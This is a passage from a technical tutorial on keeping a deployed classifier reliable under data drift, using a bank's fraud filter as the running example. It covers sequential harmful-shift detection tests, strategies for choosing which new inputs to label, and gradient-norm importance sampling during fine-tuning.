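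By Ville's inequality, money in such a game has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The bank can therefore check after every payment and raise an alarm at €20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the error rate is 2.5%, 1,000 payments with 25 errors turn €1 into about €1.80, and the money reaches €20 after about 5,100 payments. With no tolerance and bets suited to a limit of 1.5%, about 1,100 payments would be enough, so the tolerance of half a percentage point makes the alarm take almost five times as long.

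Running such a game against every possible error rate gives a confidence sequence. After t payments, the sequence contains the error rates whose games have not yet reached the alarm level. Its lower end, L_t, stays at or below the true rate at all times with probability at least 1 − c. Podkopaev and Ramdas use it as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound U on the original error rate from held-out labelled data, allowing a chance c₁ that the bound is too low.
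2. After each new label or batch, compute L_t from the errors since release, allowing a chance c₂ that it is ever too high.
3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + τ.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most c₁ + c₂. The method requires a bounded loss and independent observations, but no assumption about the kind of drift.

Using the bound U can delay the alarm considerably. If the bank measured its 1.5% error rate on 10,000 payments and sets c₁ = c₂ = 2.5%, U is about 1.74% and the alarm threshold becomes 2.24%. Detecting an error rate of 2.5% then takes about 24,000 payments instead of 5,100. More held-out data from before release would shorten this delay.

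Averaging since release also delays the alarm. If the filter makes 1.5% errors on its first 10,000 payments and 2.5% afterwards, the average reaches 2% only after another 10,000. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them rejects H₀. The guarantee is then weaker, because it ensures only that false alarms come at least 1/c steps apart on average. With c = 5% that is only 20 steps, so c has to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another remedy, whose delay is shorter when the loss rises more. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses bets to test whether the risk exceeds a limit as the data change.

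In experiments with corrupted images, the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised no alarm for most of the visible changes. For a digit classifier with a 10-point tolerance, only shifting the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although people would hardly notice it. For a second model, which outputs a set of possible labels, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm. The open-source library MAPIE now includes the method. In its *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, an upper bound of 8% on the original error gives an alarm threshold of 13%. The monitor raised no alarm on 800 stable observations, and it detected an abrupt change and a slow one, each beginning halfway through a similar stream.

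Other monitors apply the same idea to predicted probabilities, which often drift while rankings stay stable. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, tests whether a model's calibration has changed and reports much longer detection delays when drift affects only part of the input space. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) takes each month's number of defaults as given, so a change in the overall default rate does not raise an alarm by itself.

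All monitoring that uses labels depends on which labels have arrived. Labels for confirmed frauds arrive first, so to get a representative sample of labels, the bank has to wait until the dispute window closes or audit transactions at random. Three newer methods are meant to reduce this dependence on labels.

### Sequential harmful shift detection: predicting the errors

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing errors with predictions from a second model.

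1. Train an error predictor on labelled data to estimate how large the deployed model's error will be on each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose one threshold for large true errors and another for large predicted errors. Inputs above the second threshold are flagged. The thresholds should catch as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.
3. In deployment, track the share of inputs flagged so far. Subtract the share of old inputs that were falsely flagged, along with margins for sampling error.
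4. Raise an alarm when the result exceeds an upper bound on the old share of large errors, plus the tolerance.

The error predictor only has to separate large errors from small ones. In the tests on tabular data, it explained at most about a quarter of the variation in error size.

Suppose 10% of old inputs had large errors and the predictor flagged 8% of inputs, 6.5% correctly and 1.5% falsely. If it now flags 16%, the estimated share of large errors is at least 16% − 1.5% = 14.5%. With no tolerance and ignoring sampling error, this test raises an alarm when that estimate exceeds the old 10%, which happens once the flagged share exceeds 11.5%. A second, more sensitive version compares the 14.5% with the 6.5% of old inputs that were correctly flagged. It raises an alarm once the flagged share exceeds the old 8%, so any increase in flags triggers it.

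As with labels, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to stay below a chosen limit, but only if false flags never make up a larger share of the inputs so far than they did in the old data. In the second version, the guarantee covers only large errors that the predictor flags, not the model's overall error.

This guarantee can fail if the error predictor becomes less accurate. Suppose the share of inputs flagged doubles to 16%, but only 40% of flagged inputs now have large errors. If unflagged large errors still make up 3.5% of inputs, the total share with large errors is 0.4 × 16% + 3.5% = 9.9%, slightly less than before, yet both versions would still raise an alarm.

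Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments. The excess was often less than one percentage point, which they consider negligible. But with no tolerance, even a small excess can eventually cause a false alarm unless the margin for sampling error in the old data covers it. A larger tolerance would also cover it, but a team without labels can't measure the excess.

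The researchers tested the second version on data about house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They trained models with part of the data removed, then gradually brought that part back, creating more than 7,000 shifts. The method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same kind of test would have raised an alarm using the true errors, so the 83% shows how much detection is lost without labels, but doesn't account for harm that the labelled test would also have missed.

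Detection was weaker on natural shifts. With income models trained on one US state's 2014 census data and tested on other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts. Of its alarms, 1.9% were false, and the average alarm came about 430 observations after the shift began. A method that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

### D3M: disagreement between plausible models

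Several models can fit the old data about equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use such disagreement as a warning sign. Their method, D3M, has three stages:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over possible outputs. The average output is the deployed model's prediction, and random draws from the distribution stand in for alternative models.
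2. Take a batch of held-out old inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. Record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the deployed model. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. In deployment, compute the same maximum for a new batch of the same size. Raise an alarm if it is higher than in 90% of the old batches.

Suppose that in 90% of old batches of 50 inputs, no alternative disagrees with the deployed model on more than 14 inputs. If an alternative disagrees on 20 inputs in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm. D3M needs neither labels nor the training data during monitoring, which suits hospitals that cannot keep patient records on the monitoring device. But it requires a network with this special last layer, so the bank could not attach it to an existing filter of another type.

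D3M draws each alternative prediction at random from the model's class probabilities, so in the standard setting the expected disagreement on a batch is exactly one minus the model's average confidence. Taking the maximum over 5,000 draws makes the statistic noisier, but it remains closely tied to confidence. D3M therefore probably shares many of the weaknesses of confidence-based accuracy estimates.

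The theory assumes two classes and covariate shift, and covers an idealised version that searches all models with a low error on the old data. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new inputs than on the old, the false-alarm rate for a batch is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. The detection guarantee requires the maximum disagreement to be higher on the new inputs. Otherwise, the chance of an alarm is no higher than about the false-alarm rate, even if the model has become worse.

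More disagreement also does not prove more error, because the deployed model may still be right on unfamiliar inputs where the alternatives are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement would imply a loss of accuracy, but no real shift can satisfy it. Disagreement would have to rise by at least twice the distance between the old and new input distributions, and their own inequality shows that it can rise by at most the distance itself.

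The experiments used a 10% false-alarm level. The table compares the shares of harmful batches that D3M and Detectron detected. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that trains new models for each batch.

| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | D3M, 200 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 69% | 99% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 40% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
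| Tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 99% | 100% | 96% |

These figures are optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues tuned D3M's settings partly for high detection rates, then repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on old data, and reported only those. A team could discard bad runs too, since the check needs only old data, but it could not tune detection on drift that has not happened yet. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart patients with batches of 50.

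In a test on hospital records, D3M monitored a model that predicts death within 14 days. D3M gave few alarms on data from later six-month periods, when the model's performance hardly changed. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

D3M limits the false-alarm rate for each batch separately, so false alarms accumulate over repeated tests. Weekly tests at the 10% level would produce about five false alarms a year on stable data.

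Amoukou and colleagues found an even more serious false-alarm problem with Detectron. On 1,000 health records without any shift, it raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 trials, while their own method raised none. That rate suggests Detectron was badly calibrated in this setup. On all 8,593 records, including shifted ones, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false.

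### Prediction-powered risk monitoring: a few true labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the labelled test with prediction-powered inference, the correction used earlier for model judges. At every step, the team has a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones.

1. A second model predicts labels for all the inputs. Comparing the deployed model's outputs with these labels gives a predicted loss for each input.
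2. Estimate the current loss as η · (average predicted loss on the unlabelled inputs) + average of (true loss − η · predicted loss) on the labelled ones.
3. Average the estimates since release and compute a lower bound from a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original loss, plus the tolerance.

The team may adjust η, which sets how much the estimate relies on the predicted labels, at each step. They must use only earlier data to choose it, because choosing it from the current batch could bias the estimate. However poor the predicted labels are, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most c₁ + c₂, as in the fully labelled test. The true labels must come from a random sample of the current inputs.

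The correction widens the range of possible estimates. Suppose η = 1 and the predicted labels mark 3 of 15 unlabelled answers as errors. If the one labelled answer is an error but was predicted to be correct, the estimate is 0.2 + 1 − 0 = 1.2. Estimates can range from −1 to 2, so the method has to rescale them before it applies a confidence sequence for values between 0 and 1.

This rescaling removes much of the gain. Suppose the model's true and predicted error rates are both 50%, the predicted errors match the true ones 90% of the time, the alarm threshold is 42%, and each step supplies 1 true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The correction then cuts the variance of each estimate by more than half. By the paper's approximate formula, with its tuning parameter at the best value in each case, the alarm would come after about 152 steps with labels alone, 84 with the correction but no rescaling,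 and 132 with both. If the predicted labels were useless and η fell to 0, rescaling for a maximum η of 1 would still delay the alarm to about 202 steps. A bad predictor therefore leaves the false-alarm guarantee intact but can make the method slower than using labels alone.

The gains in the experiments are similarly modest. The tests on images and on a language model used 1 true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. When the images gradually became noisier, the true average error crossed the threshold at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800. A label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, a paper on models that keep adapting in deployment, raised no alarm during the experiment.

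Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error crossed the threshold at step 280. Alarms came at about step 500 with the new method and 530 with labels alone. They came earlier when the predicted labels were better, on average at step 509 with the weakest predictor and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adjusting η instead of fixing it at 1 made alarms about 20 steps earlier with weak predictors and 11 steps earlier with GPT-4.1.

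The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a bank that has to investigate each alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen all the delays. In a separate test on stable data, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% limit throughout.

### What each method gives up

| Method | Labels needed in deployment | What the false-alarm limit covers | Main assumption |
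|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Yes, for all monitored predictions | All checks together | The labelled predictions are an unbiased sample |
| Sequential harmful shift detection | None | All checks together | False flags do not become more common |
| D3M | None | One batch | Covariate shift, and no extra disagreement on harmless data |
| Prediction-powered risk monitoring | A few at each step | All checks together | The labelled inputs are a random sample |

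The reported detection speeds are hard to compare because the tasks, tolerances and false-alarm limits differ. D3M can react to 50 inputs, but it tests each batch separately and has no proof that its alarms indicate harm. The three sequential methods accumulate evidence over hundreds or thousands of observations.

The methods differ more clearly under concept drift. Neither label-free method can detect the new grocery fraud if the inputs look the same as before. Prediction-powered monitoring can, because it uses true labels, which reveal errors that the predicted labels don't.

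For the bank, the most reliable basis for an alarm is therefore a small random audit of payments, monitored with a confidence sequence. Predicted labels can speed up the alarm somewhat if they closely matched the true labels in past audits. A label-free monitor is useful alongside the audit while the bank waits for disputes to close, but its alarms are better treated as a reason to label more payments than as proof of harm.

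## Choosing which new inputs to label

After an alarm, the bank must choose which payments to label, because 100,000 may arrive in November and investigators can check only 1,000. These labels are for training, so the bank can deliberately sample some kinds of payments more heavily than others. It needs importance weights only if it also uses the labels to measure accuracy. Researchers call this kind of selection active learning.

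*Active learning for data streams* (Cacciarelli and Kulahci, 2023) distinguishes two settings. In the first, a team collects a window of inputs, ranks them and labels the highest-ranked. In the second, it must decide whether to label each input as it arrives, as a factory might have to before a product leaves the line. The bank can wait until the end of the day, so it can compare payments before choosing which to label.

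### Uncertainty, novelty, diversity and chance

Suppose these three payments are waiting to be labeled. The margin is the difference between the two highest class probabilities, and the distance is between the payment's embedding and the nearest embedding in the training data.

| Payment | Filter's fraud probability | Margin | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| €900 for electronics abroad | 48% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
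| €15 for groceries | 1% | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| €60 through a new payment app | 3% | 0.94 | 2.5 |

Uncertainty sampling selects the inputs with the least certain predictions. It can rank them by smallest margin or by highest entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes. With two classes, both give the same order. A variant trains several models and selects the inputs on which their predictions differ. With uncertainty sampling, the bank would label the electronics payment, which is useful if the boundary between fraudulent and genuine payments has moved slightly.

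Uncertainty sampling would rank the grocery payment last. The filter misclassifies the new grocery frauds with high confidence, so this method never selects them for labeling. Retraining does not correct the mistake because the new training data contains no examples of it.

Novelty sampling selects the inputs farthest from the training data, so the bank would label the app payment. *CITADEL* (2025), a method for updating malware detectors, adds such a distance to the margin and the model's confidence, because the margin alone can miss unfamiliar software. Novelty sampling suits covariate shift, but it also misses the grocery fraud, whose inputs look familiar. It may also waste labels on inputs from a broken data feed.

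Diversity sampling picks inputs that differ from one another. A common version, CoreSet, repeatedly picks the input farthest from everything already labelled or picked. This avoids labelling 100 near-copies of the same app payment, as pure novelty sampling might. CLUE, one of the rules in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026), groups inputs into clusters, giving more weight to inputs the model is uncertain about, and labels the input nearest each cluster's centre. BADGE, which *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses for comparison, also combines uncertainty with diversity.

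Diversity sampling can still miss concept drift. CoreSet avoids grocery payments because the old data already covers them. A clustering rule might select one grocery payment for labeling, but if a tenth of grocery payments are now fraudulent, there is a 90% chance that the selected one is legitimate and its label doesn't reveal the change.

Random sampling can eventually select inputs from any region, but it finds few examples of anything rare, as with the invoice errors. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 payments will contain about ten frauds.

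*Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) measured this weakness on images with and without defects. When defects made up 5% of the unlabelled pool, entropy sampling and CoreSet nearly tripled the F1 score for defects compared with random sampling at the same labelling cost. When defects made up 95% or more, the gain was negligible. A mismatch between the pool and the deployment data lowered the scores of all the rules but hardly changed the advantage over random sampling. Fraud is rarer than defects were in the 5% pool, so the bank should not rely only on random sampling to choose which inputs to label.

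### Why some labels should be random

Zliobaite, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Active learning with drifting streaming data*, note that uncertain inputs cluster around the decision boundary, while drift can occur anywhere. Their strategies therefore vary the labelling effort over time and add randomness to the selection. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes one way to add randomness: split the stream in two, then choose inputs to label by uncertainty in one part and at random in the other.

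Suppose small grocery payments make up 5% of the bank's traffic and a tenth of them are now fraudulent. If the bank chooses 200 of its 1,000 monthly labels at random, it will find on average ten small grocery payments, one of them fraudulent. The chance of finding at least one such fraud is about 63% in the first month and 95% within three months. Once retrained on a few of these frauds, the filter should become less certain about small grocery payments, and uncertainty sampling will start to select them.

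Random labels also help with monitoring. *Confidence Decision Trees* notes that inputs chosen by uncertainty are not a representative sample of the stream, and that the selection changes whenever the model does. An error monitor that uses their labels could report drift when only the selection has changed. The bank can use its 200 random labels for its accuracy audit, provided it scores the filter on them before using them for training.

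### A bound on mistakes under drift

Moroshko and Crammer (2014), in *Selective Sampling with Drift*, appear to have proved the first mistake bound for a learner that chooses its own labels while the correct classifier changes. Their algorithm gives each input a score. The sign of the score is the prediction, and its size indicates confidence. The algorithm then requests the label with probability

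g/(g + |score|)

where g is a positive constant. With g = 0.1, it always requests the label at a score of 0, half the time at 0.1 and one time in ten at 0.9. The probability never reaches zero, so even a confident prediction is sometimes checked. If the label shows a mistake, the algorithm updates the classifier and gives older examples less weight.

The bound compares the algorithm with any sequence of linear classifiers u₁, …, u_T, one for each round, which may be chosen with hindsight. The total drift V is the sum of the squared changes ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖², counted over the rounds in which the algorithm updates. Then

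expected mistakes ≤ L/γ + (g/2γ²)(A + KV) + R/(2g)

Here L is the expected loss of the comparison sequence on the inputs that the algorithm misclassified and requested labels for. A comparison classifier adds to this loss when it is wrong, or when it is right but clears the boundary by less than γ. K sets how strongly the algorithm resists change, A depends on the size of the comparison classifiers' weights and scores, and R depends on how unfamiliar the labelled inputs were. The bound requires no assumption about how the inputs arise.

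The drift terms grow as T^(2/3) · V^(1/3) when K is the best choice for a given V, so eight times as much drift over the same number of rounds doubles them. If drift continues at a steady pace, V grows in proportion to T, and so do these terms. The bound then allows a constant rate of mistakes for as long as the drift lasts.

The bound would be hard to use for planning because a team would have to estimate the drift before choosing K, and the number of labels depends on the scores rather than a fixed budget. Moroshko and Crammer also say the trade-off between labels and mistakes is unclear.

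Moroshko and Crammer's simulations are more directly useful because they show two selection rules failing. The correct classifier changed abruptly every 500 examples. BBQ, an earlier algorithm that selects inputs unlike those already labelled, was the most accurate before the first change. By then it had almost stopped selecting inputs, so it could not recover. A rule that favoured inputs with small scores also lost accuracy after a change, because the old classifier's scores were large and the rule selected few inputs, and it recovered only later. The new algorithm performed well with about 40% of examples labelled, but at 10% every method performed poorly. The simulations compared the algorithms at similar label rates but did not include purely random selection.

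### Labelling the inputs a detector flags

A newer approach labels only predictions that a detector considers unreliable. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, present Prom, a tool for models that analyse or speed up computer programs. Prom works as follows:

1. Before release, set aside about 10% of the training data as calibration examples.
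2. For each new input, find the most similar calibration examples and give closer ones more weight.
3. Compute a credibility score, the share of calibration examples with the predicted label that fit the model at least as badly as the new input does. A low share suggests novelty.
4. Compute a confidence score, which falls when several labels, or none, seem plausible.
5. Flag the prediction if both scores are low. Four versions of the test vote on the decision.

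Experts or measurements then supply the correct answers for at most 5% of the flagged inputs, and the model trains on these and its original data. Wang and colleagues tested Prom with 13 models on five tasks, creating drift with newer programs or programs from unfamiliar collections. The table gives accuracy for bug detection. For the other tasks, it gives performance relative to the best possible choice or, where stated, to performance before the drift.

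| Task | After drift | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing work among graphics-processor threads | 77.6% | 99.0% |
| Choosing compiler settings for loops | 9% below original | 1.6% below original |
| Choosing between the main and graphics processors | 63.1% | 78.9% |
| Detecting security bugs in C code | 13.5% | 72.5% |
| Tuning code for neural networks | 53.2% | 80.4% |

The first task needed just one new label. Averaged over the tasks, Prom flagged 96% of wrong predictions and 14% of correct ones.

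These results show that a few new labels can restore much of a model's performance, but they don't show that Prom chose inputs to label better than random selection would have. Wang and colleagues say that random labelling would cost more, but they did not test it with the same labelling budget. On the bug-detection task, 86.5% of predictions were wrong after the drift, so almost any random sample would have been mostly errors. On the task of choosing between processors, Prom caught every wrong prediction, but only 58% of the predictions it flagged overall were wrong. Its average F1 score of 0.74 implies that it flagged nearly everything, so its flags hardly narrowed down which inputs to label.

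It is important to compare a selection rule with random selection because elaborate rules do not always do better. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) warns that under distribution shift they can do only as well as random selection, or worse, and recommends repeating the random baseline because results vary between runs. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) cites evidence that a rule that works at one label budget can do worse than random selection at another.

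Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) included random selection in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*. Their model identifies 21 types of connected device, such as smart speakers and cameras, from records of network traffic. They trained it on data from the last three months of 2021 and tested it weekly through 2022 and 2023, on about 3.4 million records. Their detector flags a record if any of its 22 features has a value rare for the predicted device.

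Labelling every record the detector flagged and retraining weekly gave an average F1 score of 0.917, with labels for 2.66% of the traffic. The researchers then labelled random records instead, as many each week as the detector flagged in that run. The score rose to 0.965, but this took labels for 10.15% of the traffic. The totals differed because the detector was also retrained on the new labels, and it flagged fewer records when those labels were only for records it had flagged. The higher score could therefore be due to better selection, to having almost four times as many labels, or to both.

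In the week from 30 July 2022, the F1 score for the Google Nest Mini fell from 0.938 to 0.446. The following week, after the model was retrained on the flagged records, the score fell further to 0.389. The flagged records covered only part of the device's new behaviour, while random records covered much more of it.

A second experiment compared random selection with uncertainty sampling at the same budget, 0.1% of each week's traffic, or about 33 records a week. Random selection gave an average F1 score of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for labelling the least confident predictions. The difference is about three times the standard deviation across ten random runs. Azizi and colleagues did not test records selected by a detector at this budget.

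Uncertainty sampling has done better elsewhere. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detectors, found that it improved a tree-based model more than labeling the same number of randomly chosen samples each month.

### Labelling more when more has changed

Azizi and colleagues conclude that a detector is more useful for deciding how many records to label than for deciding which ones. Their behaviour-aware method always chooses records at random. To set the labelling rate, it divides the amount of traffic flagged this week by the highest weekly amount so far and multiplies by the maximum rate of 0.1%. If the detector flags half as much traffic as in its highest week, the team labels 0.05% of the traffic.

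| Method | Traffic labelled | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random records, full budget every week | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| Random records, uniformly reduced budget | 0.050% | 0.880 |
| Random records, behaviour-aware rate | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Random records, rate based on model confidence | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Least confident records | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Least confident records for each predicted device | 0.123% | 0.891 |

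In the uniformly reduced version, each week's rate was a random value between zero and 0.1%. The behaviour-aware method scored 1.4 points higher but used about 65% more labels. Linear interpolation between the reduced and full budgets suggests that random labelling would score about 0.891 with the behaviour-aware method's budget. The remaining gain of about 0.2 points is smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers did not test random labelling at a constant 0.083% each week, which would be a fair comparison. The results therefore support random selection more strongly than they support varying the rate.

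### Labelling predictions that are still moving

In test-time adaptation, a deployed image classifier adjusts some of its parameters after each batch of unlabeled images, usually to make its predictions more confident. This can reinforce its mistakes, and occasional labels help correct them. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) proposes rules for choosing when to request a label and which image to label.

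WISE-ATTA counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests one label if the count is high compared with recent batches, on the theory that a label helps more once the model has partly adapted. A pacing rule keeps the number of labels near the budget. Within the chosen batch, the method compares the current model's probabilities with those from a moving average of its past parameters, and selects the image for which they differ most.

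Suppose the average model gives an image probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes, and the current model gives 0.7 and 0.3. The distance between the two predictions is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. If both models give another image 0.5 and 0.5, the distance is zero. Uncertainty sampling would choose the second image, while WISE-ATTA would choose the first, because its prediction is still changing. On a collection of artworks and other renditions, the predictions for the most uncertain images had hardly changed.

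Huzaifa and colleagues compared ways of timing label requests, with an average of one label for every two batches of 64 images. All the methods in the table use the same rule to choose which image in a batch to label. The figures in the table are error rates.

| Test | Evenly spaced | Random batches | WISE-ATTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruptions, continuous stream | 54.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
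| Artificial corruptions, model reset for each type | 53.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Renditions, sketches and difficult photographs, ResNet-50 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 71.9% |
| The same images, vision transformer | 58.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% |

Better timing reduced the error by 0.3 to 1.3 points compared with random timing at the same budget. The researchers compared their rule for choosing an image with an earlier rule, EATTA, but not with choosing a random image from the same batch. On the continuous stream, the error rate was 53.3% for WISE-ATTA and 54.6% for EATTA, each with one label per batch, and 56.9% for the best method without labels.

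WISE-ATTA probably misses some of the model's confident errors, as uncertainty sampling does. If the model stays confidently wrong about an image throughout adaptation, its prediction doesn't change, so there is no basis for selecting the image. The experiments changed the appearance of images but not the relation between images and labels, so they do not test the method under concept drift.

Label delay is a more immediate problem. In a test with sketches and a vision transformer, WISE-ATTA's error rate was 58.0% when labels arrived immediately, 67.9% when they arrived 50 batches late and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late. EATTA's rose from 60.3% to 89.1%. By the time a label arrived, the model had changed so much that using the label to correct it could do harm. The bank's filter avoids this instability because its parameters stay fixed between retrainings, though a late label may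 still describe a type of fraud that criminals have since abandoned.

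## Importance sampling during fine-tuning

Once investigators have labelled some of November's payments, the bank can fine-tune its filter on them, usually together with older ones. At each step of fine-tuning, the bank draws a batch of labelled examples and computes the gradient of the loss on each one, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly against the average gradient. If the bank draws examples uniformly and weights them equally, each example's gradient counts equally in training. Researchers use the terms "importance sampling" and "importance weighting" for three departures from this equal treatment.

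| Procedure | How the bank draws examples | Weight on each example | What training minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm sampling | More often if their gradients are large | Corrects for the uneven drawing | The average loss on the training data, as with uniform drawing |
| Reweighting old data | Uniformly | New probability divided by old probability | An estimate of the average loss on new data |
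| High-loss picking | More often if their loss is high | None | An average tilted towards hard or mislabelled examples |

Gradient-norm sampling speeds up training but does not correct for drift. High-loss picking often changes the goal without the team intending it.

### Drawing examples by the size of their gradients

Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, developed a version of gradient-norm sampling that is cheap enough for neural networks. Suppose there are N training examples, with losses L_i and gradients ∇L_i. The bank draws example i with probability p_i and multiplies its gradient by a weight w_i. The expected update is Σ p_i w_i ∇L_i, which equals the ordinary average gradient if

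w_i = 1/(N · p_i)

This is the importance weight from the general identity, with the uniform probability 1/N in the numerator. Any positive probabilities therefore leave the training goal unchanged, but they do affect the noise. Let θ be the current parameters, θ* the best ones, η the step size and Ḡ the average gradient. In one step, the squared distance to θ* falls on average by

2η(θ − θ*) · Ḡ − η²‖Ḡ‖² − η²V

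Only V, the variance of the weighted gradient summed over all parameters, depends on the probabilities. Reducing V means reducing the mean squared length of the weighted gradients. If g_i is the length, or norm, of gradient i, that mean is

Σ p_i w_i² g_i² = (1/N²) Σ g_i²/p_i

It is smallest when p_i is proportional to g_i. All the weighted gradients then have the same length.

Suppose four payments have gradient norms of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The best sampling probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the corresponding weights are 0.5, 1, 2 and 2. Every weighted gradient then has a norm of 2, so the mean squared norm is 4. With uniform sampling, it would be (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5.5.

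Katharopoulos and Fleuret express the gain as the factor by which a uniform batch would have to grow to reduce the noise as much. They call this factor τ, which is unrelated to the tolerance in the alarm tests. For the four payments, τ = 5.5/4 = 1.375. This estimate is conservative because it ignores ‖Ḡ‖². If the average gradient has a length of 1, the variance falls from 4.5 to 3, a factor of 1.5.

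The difficulty is that the bank does not know the gradient norms in advance. A forward pass through the network gives a prediction and its loss. Gradients also require a backward pass, which takes about twice as long, and ordinary software returns only their average over the batch. Katharopoulos and Fleuret therefore replace each norm with an upper bound. By the chain rule, the gradient for any layer is a product of three factors: the gradient at the network's output, a term that carries it back to the layer, and the layer's own input. Replacing the last two with their largest values over all layers and examples gives

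g_i ≤ constant × ‖∂L_i/∂z_i‖

where z_i is the output of the last layer before the network converts it into probabilities. The constant is the same for every example, so it cancels when the bank computes p_i.

For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, ∂L_i/∂z_i is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, and computing it takes only one forward pass. If the filter gives a genuine payment a 10% probability of fraud, each class probability is off by 0.1 and the norm is 0.14. If it gives an actual fraud the same 10%, each is off by 0.9 and the norm is 1.27, so the bank draws the fraud nine times as often as the genuine payment. *Online Importance Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a similar bound, computed from the network's raw outputs.

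The bound is useful only if the other two factors vary little between examples. Katharopoulos and Fleuret checked this during training on CIFAR-100 by repeatedly drawing 128 images from a pool of 1,024. The bound reduced noise almost as much as the exact gradient norms did.

### When scoring pays for itself

Even a forward pass costs something. Let the bank score B candidates and train on b of them. Counting a forward pass as 1 and a backward pass as 2, this costs B + 3b. A uniform batch with the same noise would contain τb examples and cost 3τb. According to Katharopoulos and Fleuret, importance sampling is therefore sure to save time if

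B + 3b < 3τb

If the bank scores three candidates for every one it trains on (B = 3b), scoring is worthwhile only when τ exceeds 2. For the four payments, τ is only 1.375. At that value, the bank could score no more than 1.125 candidates for every one it trained on, which would leave it almost no choice of which to use.

Gradient norms are nearly equal at the start of training from scratch, so τ is close to 1. It rises once the model handles most examples well and a few still produce large gradients. The algorithm therefore turns importance sampling on only when it expects a gain:

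1. Train on uniform batches of b examples. Use the forward passes that training needs anyway to keep a running estimate of τ.
2. When τ exceeds a threshold, draw B candidates uniformly and compute the bound for each.
3. Draw b of them, with replacement, in proportion to the bound. Weight each by 1/(B · p_i) and update the model.
4. Re-estimate τ, and go back to uniform batches if it falls below the threshold.

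The saving is less certain than the condition suggests, because the candidates are themselves a random sample. Suppose a tenth of the training examples have a gradient norm of 1, the rest have a norm of 0.1, and the gradients mostly cancel out. Then τ is about 3, and scoring 3b candidates appears worthwhile. But even a perfect draw from the candidates only reproduces their average gradient, which is as noisy as that of a uniform batch of 3b. The draw adds its own noise, so the selected batch is about as precise as a uniform batch of 1.5b. The selected batch takes 6b units of computing and the uniform one 4.5b. With 3b candidates and gradients that mostly cancel out, τ would have to exceed 6 before scoring saved any computing.

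The measured results were nevertheless good. Katharopoulos and Fleuret gave each method the same computing time and averaged three runs. The table shows test errors.

| Task | Uniform | Gradient-norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 8.7% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 34% | 32% |
| Indoor scenes in 67 categories, fine-tuned | 33.74% | 28.06% |
| Handwritten digits read one pixel at a time | 11.39% | 10.55% |

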